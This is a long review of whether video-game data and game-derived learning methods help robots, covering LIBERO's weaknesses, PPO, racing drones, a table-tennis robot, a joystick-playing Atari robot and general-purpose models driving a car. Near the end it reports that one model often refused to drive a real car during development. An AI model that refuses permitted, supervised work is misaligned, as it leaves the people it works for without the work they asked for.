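Both experiments rely mainly on LIBERO, so their value for robotics depends on whether policies that score higher on LIBERO also do better on real robots. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PolaRiS*. They measured several general-purpose policies, including π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, on six real tasks in six scenes, with 20 attempts per policy and task. They also fine-tuned the policies on LIBERO's largest set of demonstrations and ran 4,500 simulated attempts with each. Nearly all of the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but their performance on the real arms ranged from good to poor.

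The comparison included only a handful of policies, and Jain and colleagues were promoting their own simulator. But they gave LIBERO a fair chance by using about ten times as much compute on it as on their own method and reporting the stage of fine-tuning at which its scores best matched real-world results.

One reason for the poor prediction is that LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that only the objects' starting positions differ between training and testing, by amounts that are hard to see, while the instructions, objects and surroundings stay the same. A policy can therefore do well by memorising movements. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further or changed the task slightly, OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% to almost zero. π0.5 did better, but scored only 38% on the Goal suite when the objects were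 moved.

When told to pick up the salad dressing, one policy reached for the usual spot even when there was no bottle there. It picked up a tin of soup that had been put in the bottle's place, and it still fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was just "xxx". *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes similar problems across more models, with success falling from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position.

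Newer models do better on altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one scores 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO and, without further training, 80.03% on the 10,030 altered versions from *LIBERO-Plus*. It still succeeds 94.9% of the time when the lighting changes, but only 60.8% of the time when the robot starts in a different position. *LIBERO-RIG* shows how much models still differ. When the camera was moved, π0.5 fell from 98.4% to 75.2% on the Spatial suite, while another model, LingBot-VA, fell from 95.0% to 36.4% on the harder Long suite.

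Scores on the ordinary tasks also hide differences between models because they are now close to 100%. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 98.7%, so the 96.6% in D2E is good but no longer unusual. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two models both scored 95.00% on the ordinary tasks, but their average scores differed by 7.71 points once the test added disturbances such as corrupted images and delayed commands.

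In LIBERO's defence, *MolmoB0T* (2026) notes that the benchmark's designers meant it for policies trained on its own demonstrations, and holds that scores do track real performance under those conditions. That would make LIBERO a reasonable test of how well a network learns a fixed set of tasks from a fixed set of examples. Jain and colleagues were asking the harder question of how well a policy will work in a real room that is new to it.

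Simulation in general is not the cause either, since results in some simulators closely match real ones. Results in the simulator that Jain and colleagues built from video scans of real rooms had an average correlation of 0.9 with real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four policies in the same order as a large real-robot benchmark, although a random ranking would match 1 time in 24.

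Jain and colleagues also tested whether simulated images or simulated physics hurt performance more. They ran one policy with real camera images and simulated physics, and its performance didn't drop. With simulated images and real physics, it dropped by about 25%. This is mildly encouraging for games, whose graphics have improved much more than their physics. But the physics in this test came from a simulator built for robotics, and the tasks were slow ones with rigid objects. Less accurate physics, such as a mug passing through a table, would presumably have hurt performance more.

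In the gameplay experiments, the LIBERO gains reflect real improvement at learning LIBERO's tasks, because both networks in each comparison were given the same test and its flaws don't favour either of them. The scores don't show whether gameplay made the network better at dealing with new situations or just quicker to memorise movements. If the argument for varied games is right, the network should deal better with new situations, and the altered versions of LIBERO could be used to check this without any new training. If the score of the network pretrained on games fell less than the baseline's when the camera or the objects were moved, that would be better evidence for transfer than another point or two on the ordinary test.

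### A game about handling objects

*From Gameplay to Policy* reports the strongest real-robot result so far, using a purpose-built virtual-reality kitchen game. Li, Zhu and colleagues pretrained a small network on ten hours of play to predict where to touch an object and where it should end up. A robot policy used these predictions as extra input. The robot, a humanoid with a simple gripper, had ten demonstrations for each of three tasks: moving an object, pouring and using a tool.

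The robot succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts with the game-trained network and in 30 of 60 without it. Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested the policy with the same additional network but no training on the game, a control that D2E lacks. It succeeded in 28 of 60 attempts, so the benefit didn't come from having a larger network. The gain over this control is 22 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 to 39. The interval is wide but, unlike the one for the cube task, excludes zero.

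Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using game data. The control network had no pretraining for its job, and a network pretrained on ordinary video of people cooking might have done as well as the one pretrained on the game. Li, Zhu and colleagues found the game's labels cleaner than those from a collection of such videos, but didn't train a robot on the videos.

The result also probably won't carry over to commercial games. In simulated tests, leaving out the predicted point of contact lowered performance by 7.7 points, more than twice as much as leaving out the predicted end position. A player of this game shows exactly where to take hold of a bowl. In *Valheim*, the player presses a key and the object goes into the character's inventory, so the recording contains no point of contact to learn from.

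Gameplay pretraining helped less when the policy had more robot data. On three LIBERO tasks, pretraining on the game added 10.0 points with five demonstrations per task and 4.3 points with 50. This fits the idea that gameplay mainly substitutes for missing robot data.

These results also give a rough estimate of $w$, the number of hours of robot data that one hour of play can replace. With five demonstrations per task plus the game, the policies averaged 74.7%. With 50 demonstrations per task and no game, they averaged 76.5%. So the ten hours of play helped slightly less than 45 more demonstrations for each of the three tasks, or 135 in total. LIBERO demonstrations average about eight seconds, based on the frame counts that Shan and colleagues give, so 135 of them last about 18 minutes. That puts $w$ at no more than about 0.03, so play is worth using only if it costs less than a thirtieth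 as much per hour as robot data.

That is a small benefit from ten hours of play if it covers only three tasks. But the players weren't practising those tasks specifically, and the same ten hours could also help with others. If the gain held across 30 tasks, the same calculation would give a $w$ of about 0.3.

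## Learning methods that moved from games to fast robots

Pretraining on gameplay has given robots modest gains in a few tests. Learning methods that became famous through games have a much better record. Researchers have used them to train drones that have beaten world champions in races and robots that have beaten professionals at table tennis. They trained the networks in simulators built for the purpose, without reusing any weights trained on games.

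### Proximal policy optimisation

Several of these robots learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017. In reinforcement learning the policy produces its own training data, so a policy that changes too much after a few lucky attempts may start to play badly and then have only bad play to learn from. PPO removes most of the incentive for large changes in a single update.

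For each action in the latest batch of attempts, PPO computes the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)},$$

the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. It also needs an estimate, $A_t$, of how much better the action turned out than expected. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. Training then maximises

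$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right],$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose the runner's policy gave jumping a probability of 10%, the runner jumped, and the jump went better than expected. Training raises the probability, but above 12% the objective stops growing, so this jump doesn't push the probability any higher until the next batch. If the jump went badly, training lowers the probability, and the jump stops having an effect below 8%. The minimum in the formula lets training correct a change in the wrong direction. If updates from other situations lower the probability of a good jump to 5%, the objective still counts the full drop, and training pushes the probability back up.

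PPO's formula doesn't depend on what an action is, so the same code can train a policy that presses keys or one that drives four motors. But PPO discards each batch of data after a few passes, so it needs far more attempts than a physical robot could make. Training therefore usually runs in a fast simulator.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated walking robots as well as on Atari games, so its later success with robots is only partly a transfer from games.

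### From *Dota 2* to a robot hand

OpenAI's robot hand is a clearer case of a learning method moving from games to robots. The company used PPO and its own large-scale training code to train OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the reigning world champions at the strategy game *Dota 2* in 2019. In 2018 it used the same code to train a human-like robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a requested position. The hand's network was trained on about a hundred years of simulated experience.

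OpenAI's main addition for the hand was domain randomisation, which meant changing the simulated block's size and mass, the friction, the motor strength and other properties between attempts. On the real hand, the resulting policy typically completed 13 turns in a row before dropping the block or getting stuck. A policy trained without the randomisation typically completed none.

In 2019 the same hand was used to solve a Rubik's cube. The training software now automatically widened the range of simulated physical conditions whenever the policy performed well across the current range, and practice grew to about 13,000 simulated years. The hand completed the hardest scrambles in two of ten attempts and easier ones in six of ten. An ordinary solving program chose which face to turn, and the network controlled only the finger movements.

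The robot hand project reused the game project's algorithm and the software that could run it on thousands of processors. It could hardly have reused the weights, because the *Dota 2* network received numbers describing heroes and buildings, and nothing it had learned about them would help a finger push a block.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Drones leave much less time to react. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a small drone that raced three human champions around a 75-metre lap with seven gates. Its policy is a tiny network with two layers of 128 units. Other software finds the corners of the gates in the camera image, combines them with motion-sensor readings, and gives the policy only 31 numbers, which describe the drone's position and movement, the next gate and the previous action.

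The researchers trained this policy with PPO in a simulator that reproduced the drone's propellers, motor controller and draining battery. A hundred simulated drones flew in parallel, and 100 million training steps took 50 minutes on one workstation.

They then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds while external motion-capture cameras measured its exact position. The recordings differed from the simulation in two ways. The real drone accelerated differently, and this difference was largely repeatable, so the simulator corrected each prediction using the five most similar recorded moments. The drone's estimates of its own position were also wrong, but more randomly, so the researchers fitted a statistical model of these errors for the simulator to sample from. Training for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator produced the racing policy.

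Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. With so few races, its true win rate could be from about 40% to 80%, so the result puts Swift level with the champions but doesn't show that it was better. It flew the fastest race, by half a second. Only two of its ten losses came from being slower. Four came from hitting a gate and four from hitting the other drone, which it had no information about.

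### Randomised or measured physics

Swift's designers used real-world measurements to correct the simulator instead of randomising the physics. A team from Delft University of Technology took nearly the opposite approach for the Abu Dhabi race of April 2025, where the organisers supplied the drones, chose the track and banned motion capture. Because of these conditions, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, trained most of their PPO policies with nearly every physical property, including thrust, drag and motor response, varied by 40–50%. During the fastest real lap, the drone stayed under control even though the forces on it sometimes differed from the basic model by 30% or more.

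This success seems to conflict with a test by Kaufmann and colleagues. In simulation, a policy trained with randomised physics couldn't complete one lap once they added realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors. The results probably differ because their randomised policy had trained on a simplified model of flight, while the Delft team had added terms for the drag and propeller effects that appear at high speed. Randomising a simulator's parameters can compensate for inaccurate values, but not for effects that the simulator leaves out.

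Randomisation also makes policies slower. The Delft team's fastest policy trained with thrust varied by only 15%. Its most reliable policy, which completed 88% of its 43 flights, trained with 50% variation and took about seven seconds longer over the two-lap course. The two policies also had different rewards, so randomisation may not explain the whole gap.

Two other problems had little to do with training, and players of racing games don't face them. Hard turns overloaded the motion sensor, which then gave wild readings and caused several crashes. Engineers wrote a rule by hand that ignores the sensor when its readings differ too much from the flight model. A badly placed cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera images in ten recorded flights.

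The Delft drone beat three human world champions in knockout heats. None of the three recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone didn't finish the final either. Its wins therefore came from the pilots' failures, but it was also faster, with a best heat of 16.59 seconds compared with 19.14 for the fastest heat any human completed in the tournament.

*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported this victory in October 2026. By then a human had won the next championship. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes the best-of-nine final in January 2026, in which the pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from another team, TII Racing. According to DroneDJ, the score was tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the last race. Drones and champions still seem closely matched when both have to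 rely on onboard cameras.

### A training league from *StarCraft II*

The Delft drone also flew into another team's drone in a four-drone race, because it could not detect other drones. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a method taken directly from a game. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in *StarCraft II* in 2019 (Moufarek and Bolton), in a league of varied opponents. An agent that practises against only one opponent learns to exploit that opponent's habits and may lose to others.

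In the drone league, the learning policy races earlier versions of itself 75% of the time. If there are $K$ saved versions, numbered from oldest to newest, it meets version $k$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{k^{0.9}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} j^{0.9}}.$$

With 55 versions, the newest is about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest, but old versions always have some chance of appearing. In the remaining races, opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 policies, including reckless ones that trained alone and do not react to other drones.

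Unlike most projects of this kind, this one tested whether the borrowed method was better than simpler ones. All the policies were trained with PPO but differed in the opponents they trained against. In simulated races between four copies of the same policy, those trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Policies trained together in a fixed group avoided each other almost perfectly, but completed only about 60% of a race on average when they flew against copies of themselves. League-trained policies completed about 90%. Training policies only against earlier versions of themselves worked equally well with four drones, and the wider league helped mainly in races with more drones. Even with the league, completion fell to 56% in races of eight.

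On real drones, a league-trained policy finished first in all nine races against Schaepper, five with one autonomous drone and four with three. On average, he completed little more than half the race before crashing, but his best practice lap, 5.19 seconds, was almost as fast as the policy's 5.10. He had only the view from his drone's camera, while motion-capture cameras gave the autonomous drones the position and speed of every competitor, a large advantage in a crowded race. Geles and colleagues name onboard vision as a next step.

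They also credit self-play with producing safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints". This is true only in a narrow sense, because the reward penalised collisions and flying within 20 centimetres of another drone. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, a 2025 project, is a purer test of competition. It rewarded drones for winning but not for flying fast, and they still learned to fly fast and race tactically. The policies worked on real drones without further training.

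### A table-tennis robot

In table tennis, the ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and often reaches the other player in less than a quarter of a second. *HITTER* (2025), a project on humanoid table tennis, describes an earlier DeepMind robot as playing at the level of a human amateur. Sony AI's robot Ace, a six-jointed arm on a base that slides in two directions, has since beaten professionals. It learned to rally through reinforcement learning in simulation.

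Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that the simulator had to include the lag between a command and the robot's movement. They recorded how each joint responds to commands and fitted a separate model to each one, with a delay of between zero and three milliseconds. When the racket moves at 22 metres per second, it can be 12.8 centimetres behind its commanded position, so a policy trained in a simulator without this lag would swing late. With the fitted models, the simulator predicted the racket's position to within about 0.06 centimetres on average.

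In matches against elite players, one of the robot's joints came within about 6% of its motor's limit, and a larger motor raised that margin to 54%. On an industrial arm the team had used earlier, air resistance on the racket alone was enough to trigger emergency stops. For safety, the rules for Ace's matches forbid players from entering the other side of the court, and the two sides never swap ends.

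In its first official matches, in April 2025, Ace won three of five against elite amateurs and lost both against professionals, as Walia (2026) reports in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. The team then retrained it with larger networks, a reward for moving early to where the ball would arrive, and shots recorded in earlier matches. The team also updated the physics models with the new data and, as Swift's designers had done, used machine learning to correct errors in the equations' predictions.

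Between February and April 2026, Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). It won every match against the two highest-ranked, Miu Hirano and Miyuu Kihara. It did worse against the four men, winning all its matches against one, half against another, one in three against another and none against the last. The matches were short, the best of three games, and most opponents had never faced Ace before. Five of the nine sessions were internal, without outside umpires. Hirano guessed that Ace would rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, which fits the results reasonably well.

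### Sensing and delay

All four systems have less delay than people do, but their figures measure different things.

| Robot | Cameras | Delay (ms) | What the delay covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | one onboard, 30 Hz | 40 | sensing to control |
| Delft drone | one onboard, 90 Hz | 17 | camera images, as simulated |
| League-trained drones | 42 external, up to 400 Hz | 0–40 | random delay added in training |
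| Ace | nine external for position, 200 Hz | 20.2 | the whole system |

Expert drone pilots take about 220 ms to react, and Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives about 230 ms for elite table-tennis players. Ace, Sony AI's table-tennis robot, reacts in 20.2 ms. In that time, a mug sliding across a table at about 0.5 m/s would move one centimetre, but a fast ball moves 40 centimetres, so even Ace has to predict where the ball will be.

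The Delft drone also corrects its position estimates for delay. The software works out where the drone was when the camera took the picture, then replays the motion-sensor readings since that moment. In simulation, this cut the position error from 28.9 to 10.3 centimetres. The policy sends motor commands 500 times per second, compared with 50 for the league-trained drones and 1,000 for the controller that moves Ace's joints.

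The short delays help explain the wins, and they depend on small networks and specialised sensors.

### What Gran Turismo Sophy could skip

Sony AI had earlier built Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that beat some of the world's best players of the racing game *Gran Turismo* in 2021. At least one researcher, Peter Dürr, worked on both Sophy and Ace. Sophy had to follow a fast line, overtake, and avoid contact, a task that looks much like drone racing. Sophy learned by a reinforcement learning method other than PPO.

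Sophy trained in the same game in which it raced, so its designers had no reality gap to cross. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that game-playing agents in general can practise in "an exact replica of the testing conditions". Sophy also received its speed and the positions of the track and other cars directly from the game, so it needed no camera, no software to find the edge of the road, and no correction for a sensor that fails in a hard turn. A crash delayed it by a few seconds but broke no parts.

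The designers still had to decide what counted as good driving. An agent rewarded only for its position may ram its rivals, so Sophy needed penalties for dangerous contact, much as the drones did. Leite and colleagues list reward design and the need for vast amounts of practice among the problems games and robotics share.

In one respect the game was less convenient than a robot simulator: it ran only on PlayStation consoles and only in real time, so training took days even with many cars on each console. Swift's simulator, by contrast, produced more than 30,000 steps per second on one workstation. Researchers can't easily speed up a commercial game, take it apart or adjust it to match a particular machine.

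### How far the evidence goes

These projects show convincingly that a policy can learn very fast reactions in simulation and use them on hardware. Several groups have done it with different machines. The Delft team did it on a track and with drones that someone else had chosen, and Ace returns a professional's smash using reflexes it learned in simulation.

The evidence that games improved the methods is good but narrower. The best example is league training, which came from *StarCraft II* and outperformed simpler training in a direct comparison. There is less evidence for PPO. Swift's designers compared their PPO-trained system with an older approach that plans the fastest path in advance, which was quicker in an idealised simulation but failed under realistic conditions. They didn't compare PPO with other learning algorithms, so their results can't show that the best method for games is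 also the best for drones.

These results don't show that playing commercial games teaches a robot anything. The successful teams worked hard to make their simulators resemble a particular machine, down to a joint's three-millisecond delay. Even so, the Delft team's simulator predicted flight times well but crash rates poorly, because it left out errors in the drone's vision. A commercial game doesn't model the drone at all, so it would presumably predict the drone's behavior much less accurately.

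The robots also lack the skill that supporters of games cite most often, acting directly on a changing picture. Swift, the Delft drone and Ace all use separate software to turn images into positions before the policy acts. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which trains a drone to fly from vision without that separate step, notes that no earlier system of its kind had reached champion level with all its computing on board. Gameplay could conceivably help train such systems, since learning to interpret images takes a lot of data. Researchers could test this by pretraining such a drone's network on a flying game and comparing it with a network that spent the same computing time in the drone's own simulator.

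## Tests on real machines

The racing drones and the table-tennis robot learned in matched simulators, not in video games. Three projects from 2026 connect games and machines more directly, and they are listed here from the strongest evidence to the weakest. In the first, a robot plays Atari with a real joystick. In the second, general-purpose models steer a car, and some of the same models have also been tested in live games. In the third, a company has used a network trained on gameplay clips to control a walking robot.

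### A robot that plays Atari

Javed and colleagues built their joystick robot at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. Three small motors move the stick and press the fire button. A second device runs the game at 60 frames per second on a five-inch screen, which a camera films. Black-and-white markers around the picture let the learning program find the screen and detect when it has won or lost a point. The whole system costs less than $1,000 to build.

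The game software is the usual Arcade Learning Environment with its eighteen actions, but the route between the game and the network differs from the one in earlier Atari experiments and is slow. To time it, Javed and colleagues displayed a marker that stood for one joystick movement and measured how long the matching signal took to appear on the joystick's wires. Excluding the network's computing time, most movements took about 165 ms, and the fastest listed took 123 ms.

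The agent chooses an action 15 times per second, so it has chosen two more by the time the camera can show the effect of the first. Its network receives a running summary of its recent actions along with the picture, which probably helps it account for moves that haven't shown up on the screen yet.

The network learned from scratch on the robot, with no simulator and no recordings of human play. Javed and colleagues used the same settings for six games: *Pong*, *Seaquest*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Assault*, *Asterix* and *Kangaroo*. They did four or five runs per game, each lasting five and a half hours, for a total of about 145 hours. Nobody had to intervene, and the agent improved at all six games. This is good evidence that a learning method from games can work on a physical machine with a human-like delay. But the task is still a game, and choosing among eighteen preset movements is much easier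 than holding a cup.

The robot needed many repairs before it could run for that long. Plastic gears wore out and screws came loose. The robot's jerky movements also wore out the joystick, a model that people use for long periods without trouble. Gentler motor settings saved the joystick, but then a motor that couldn't reach its target drew so much current that someone had to restart it. The researchers fixed this with a simple rule they call a reflex, which runs in its own fast loop. When the current gets too high, the reflex cancels the motor's target and lets the motor go slack for a millisecond. Like System 0 in Figure's humanoid robots, it works beneath the part that decides what to do, a layer that isn't needed when an Atari game is played in software.

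### The same game on another copy of the robot

In a second experiment, Javed and colleagues let agents learn the six games for six hours, saved the policies, and tested each one on the robot it had learned on and on a second robot of the same design with its own joystick. In all six games, the policies did worse on the second robot. The drop was largest in games that depend on exact timing. In *Pong*, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

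The two robots presumably differed only in details, such as friction or the exact angle at which the joystick registers a movement, but when timing matters, such small differences are enough to affect the result.

Since the game was the same on both robots, the loss must come from the hardware. It is only part of what the hardware costs, however. If $S$ is a policy's score, the full cost is

$$S_{\text{software}} - S_{\text{copy}} = \left(S_{\text{software}} - S_{\text{own}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{copy}}\right).$$

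The first difference on the right is the drop in score from playing through a camera and a joystick instead of directly in software. The second is the drop from moving the policy from its own robot to another copy of that robot. Javed and colleagues measured only the second. They could measure the first by training the same agent in software for the same number of hours and comparing the scores.

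The scores could also have fallen because the second robot was worse than the first. A follow-up experiment with *Pong* and *Kangaroo* partly addresses this. The agent kept learning after it moved to the other robot, and its play improved. At least part of the loss therefore came from a mismatch that more training could repair, although each game had only two or three such runs.

A policy lost some of its skill when it moved between two copies of one robot, even though the game, the actions and the kind of camera image stayed the same. A network trained on *Valheim* would have to cope with a different body, different actions and different physics, so it is very unlikely to control an arm well without training on that arm. Supporters of gameplay pretraining plan to fine-tune, and the follow-up suggests that further training on the new machine does help.

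Researchers have already compared many learning algorithms on Atari games in software, where the game waits for each action. They could run the same algorithms on the robot to test whether the ranking stays the same. Javed and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so they have no ranking to compare. Testing ten algorithms on six games, with four runs of five and a half hours each, would take 1,320 hours, or 55 days on one robot, which is slow but feasible. Any change in the ranking would come from the delay and the hardware, because the task would be identical.

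### A Toyota on a cone course

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gave four general-purpose models control of a real car, a 2022 Toyota Corolla, in an empty car park. The models probably had no special training in driving. A small computer on the windscreen supplied the camera images and passed the models' commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

A model could request new images, send a movement command or stop the car. Each movement command set a direction, a steering amount, a speed of up to 3.5 metres per second and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The car followed the command until the time ran out, then braked. A new command immediately replaced the old one. As in a live game, the car could keep moving while the model computed its next action.

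The course ran for 127 metres between lines of cones, with a left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends, and ended in a marked parking area. Each model could make up to three attempts in a single conversation, and after each failure it had to write down what had gone wrong. A safety driver sat with one foot over the brake and ended all ten failed attempts.

Ramabadran and colleagues measured progress as the furthest point the car reached along the centre line while within four metres of it. The delay in the table is the median time between a driving order and the model's previous tool call, such as a request for images. The last column counts the orders that arrived while the previous one was still running.

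| Model | Attempt 1 (%) | Attempt 2 (%) | Attempt 3 (%) | Delay (s) | Orders in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 100 | – | 4.9 | 4 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 10 | 45 | 22.2 | 0 of 12 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12.5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.4 | 1 of 6 |

Only Astra finished. It reached the parking area 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first order, averaging about 0.45 metres per second. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute.

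Still, a general-purpose model drove a real car around a course from camera images. How close the others came is less certain, because the scores depend on how far off course the car is allowed to go. On Astra's first attempt, the car swung 5.4 metres wide before coming back. That attempt scored 49% with a four-metre limit, but would have scored 17% with a three-metre limit.

### Driving on old images

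Like the sliding mug, the car kept moving between each image and the action based on it. With Astra, it moved a median of about four metres, nearly its own length. In Grok's second attempt, the car rolled 7.4 metres in the 17 seconds between the last image and the last command, and then crossed the cone line.

Astra finished mainly by driving more slowly. In its review of the first attempt, it noted that the car had travelled several metres during each round of interpretation and tool calls, and proposed slowing down near bends. On the second attempt, it commanded speeds of 0.5–0.8 metres per second, down from 0.7–1.5, and requested images 33 times instead of 13. If the response to an image takes five seconds, a car travels 7.5 metres in that time at 1.5 metres per second, but only 3 metres at 0.6 metres per second.

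Slowing down is sensible in an empty car park, but it doesn't work in many fast tasks, such as catching a mug with a robot arm or fighting enemies in *Apex Legends*, because the mug and the enemies don't slow down too. Astra's success therefore shows that the model can compensate for its latency when it controls the pace, which is a different skill from reacting quickly.

The car stood still for much of the test, often while the model worked out its next order. Of the 53 orders that followed an earlier one, 48 arrived after the earlier one had run out and the car had begun braking. In Fable's second attempt, the car moved for only 15% of the time. Fable once acted on an image that was 55 seconds old, but the car had moved only 2.1 metres since the image was taken. DrivingBench therefore falls between live and paused evaluation, and where it falls depends partly on how long each model sets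 its orders to last.

Stopping a car affects how it drives next, whereas a paused game resumes from exactly the same state. The Corolla's steering system turns the wheel only when the car is rolling. From a standstill, the wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a turn, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was moving. The car also tended to lurch forward when it started. On its third attempt, Sol commanded a speed of one metre per second and the car reached 2.8. A model that keeps stopping the car to think therefore has more trouble with tight corners.

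The models also received a misleading figure. Their instructions said that a 90-degree turn at full steering and one metre per second would take about 60 seconds. In the test itself, the car's turning circle had a radius of about 16 metres, so a quarter turn was

$$\frac{\pi}{2} \times 16 \approx 25 \text{ metres},$$

and took about 25 seconds. The 60-second figure came from an earlier calibration run. All four models received it, so it didn't favour any of them directly, but it may have hurt a model that trusted its instructions more than one that watched how the car responded.

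### Slow responses were not the main problem

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first bend, within roughly the first 15 metres of the course. Ramabadran and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to misreading the cones. The models could see both lines of cones but misjudged which side of the first diagonal line the lane was on, an error that a faster computer wouldn't have corrected. Sol based its decision on the colours of the cones, which didn't indicate where the lane was.

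The delays support this explanation. Astra was the fastest model and got furthest, but among the other three, the slower a model was, the further it got. Fable was the slowest and got furthest of the three, while Sol was almost as fast as Astra and got least far. The results show that on this course, where the car could stop and wait, a model's speed mattered less than whether it understood the picture, though there were too few attempts to show that being slow helps.

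Models also didn't always stop making a mistake once they had identified it. After its second attempt, Sol correctly identified its error about colours, and it said at the start of the third that it would ignore them. It then gave two orders to drive straight ahead and failed at the same place. Grok noted that it should send each new order before the old one ran out, but all its later orders still came too late. The review seems to have helped Fable. On its third attempt, it kept the diagonal line on the correct side, passed the first bend and drove 45% of the course before turning too gently at a right-hand bend.

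Game agents also have trouble acting on what they know, as earlier work cited by Ramabadran and colleagues found. But restarting a browser game takes almost no effort. Models using AutoPILOT could restart up to 20 times, whereas this driving test allowed at most three attempts, each of which needed a safety driver and an empty car park.

### Do live games predict the better driver?

All four models except Grok 4.6 also appear in Realtime-Bench, the set of 50 live game and web tasks. Tang and colleagues tested these three at low and high reasoning effort, while Ramabadran and colleagues used medium effort. The live scores below are averages of three runs.

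| Model | Best driving progress (%) | Live tasks, low effort (%) | Live tasks, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 18.0 | 10.7 |

At high effort, the order is the same as on the cone course. At low effort, Sol and Fable change places. One way to express this is Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

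where $n$ is the number of models, $C$ is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Three models make three pairs. At high effort all three agree, so $\tau$ is 1. At low effort two agree and one doesn't, so $\tau$ is 1/3. The apparent strength of the evidence thus depends on a setting that the two tests didn't share.

Even the perfect match is weak evidence, because a random ranking of three models would match the driving results one time in six. The scores are also uncertain. Fable led Sol by three tasks out of 50 at high effort, and Sol led by one at low effort.

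In the driving test, Fable placed second only because of its third attempt. On the first attempts, the only ones that don't build on an earlier failure, Fable got about 11 metres along the course, Grok 10 and Sol 8. The car's satellite positioning was typically accurate to about 0.9 metres, and a different starting image or a slightly different phrase in a model's reasoning could easily have changed the order. The only clear result is that Astra did better than the rest.

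Simpler explanations than quick reactions could also account for Astra's lead. Astra is the strongest of these models at many tasks, including the web tasks in Realtime-Bench, which depend less on reaction speed. Most of the failures in DrivingBench came from misreading the scene, so an ordinary test of image understanding might also have ranked Astra first.

The models also ran in different software. Astra and Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex, Fable in Anthropic's Claude Code and Grok in Cursor. Each program adds its own instructions and delays, so the results compare combinations of model and software.

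Results on real machines also depend on whether a model is willing to act. During development, Astra often refused to drive a real car, while Sol agreed given the same instructions. Astra was the best driver in the final test, but it would have come last if it had refused. Testing the models on live games wouldn't have revealed this risk, because models rarely object to playing a game like Snake.

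A larger comparison would be fairly cheap. Ten models make 45 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would agree on at least 34 of them only about 2% of the time. That much agreement between the driving test and the live games would be hard to explain by chance. Each model would also need several separate conversations. In DrivingBench, computing for all four models cost $15.40, and the eleven attempts lasted less than 19 minutes in total. Repeating the trial ten times would cost about $150 and take around three hours of driving, plus the time to return the car to the start.

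### A walking robot and eight minutes of data

General Intuition, a New York company, makes the boldest claim about model weights trained on commercial games. It trains its models on clips from Medal, a service for sharing gameplay recordings. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) puts Medal's audience at more than 17 million players a month, who are on track to upload three billion clips a year.

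According to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), these clips record which button the player pressed and when. The company therefore doesn't have to infer actions from the picture, as it would with most gameplay video. Inferring actions produced many errors in D2E's pseudo-labels.

The company's main physical demonstration is a four-legged robot walking around an office. Silicon Canals describes a model trained entirely on games that could control the robot after fine-tuning on eight minutes of real-world data. The robot had only a front camera and had to deal with people walking past and objects that appeared in its way. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* adds that the robot explored by default and sometimes clipped a chair leg or a bin. Nearby, an agent running on the same model had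 been playing a game similar to *Fortnite* for 100 hours.

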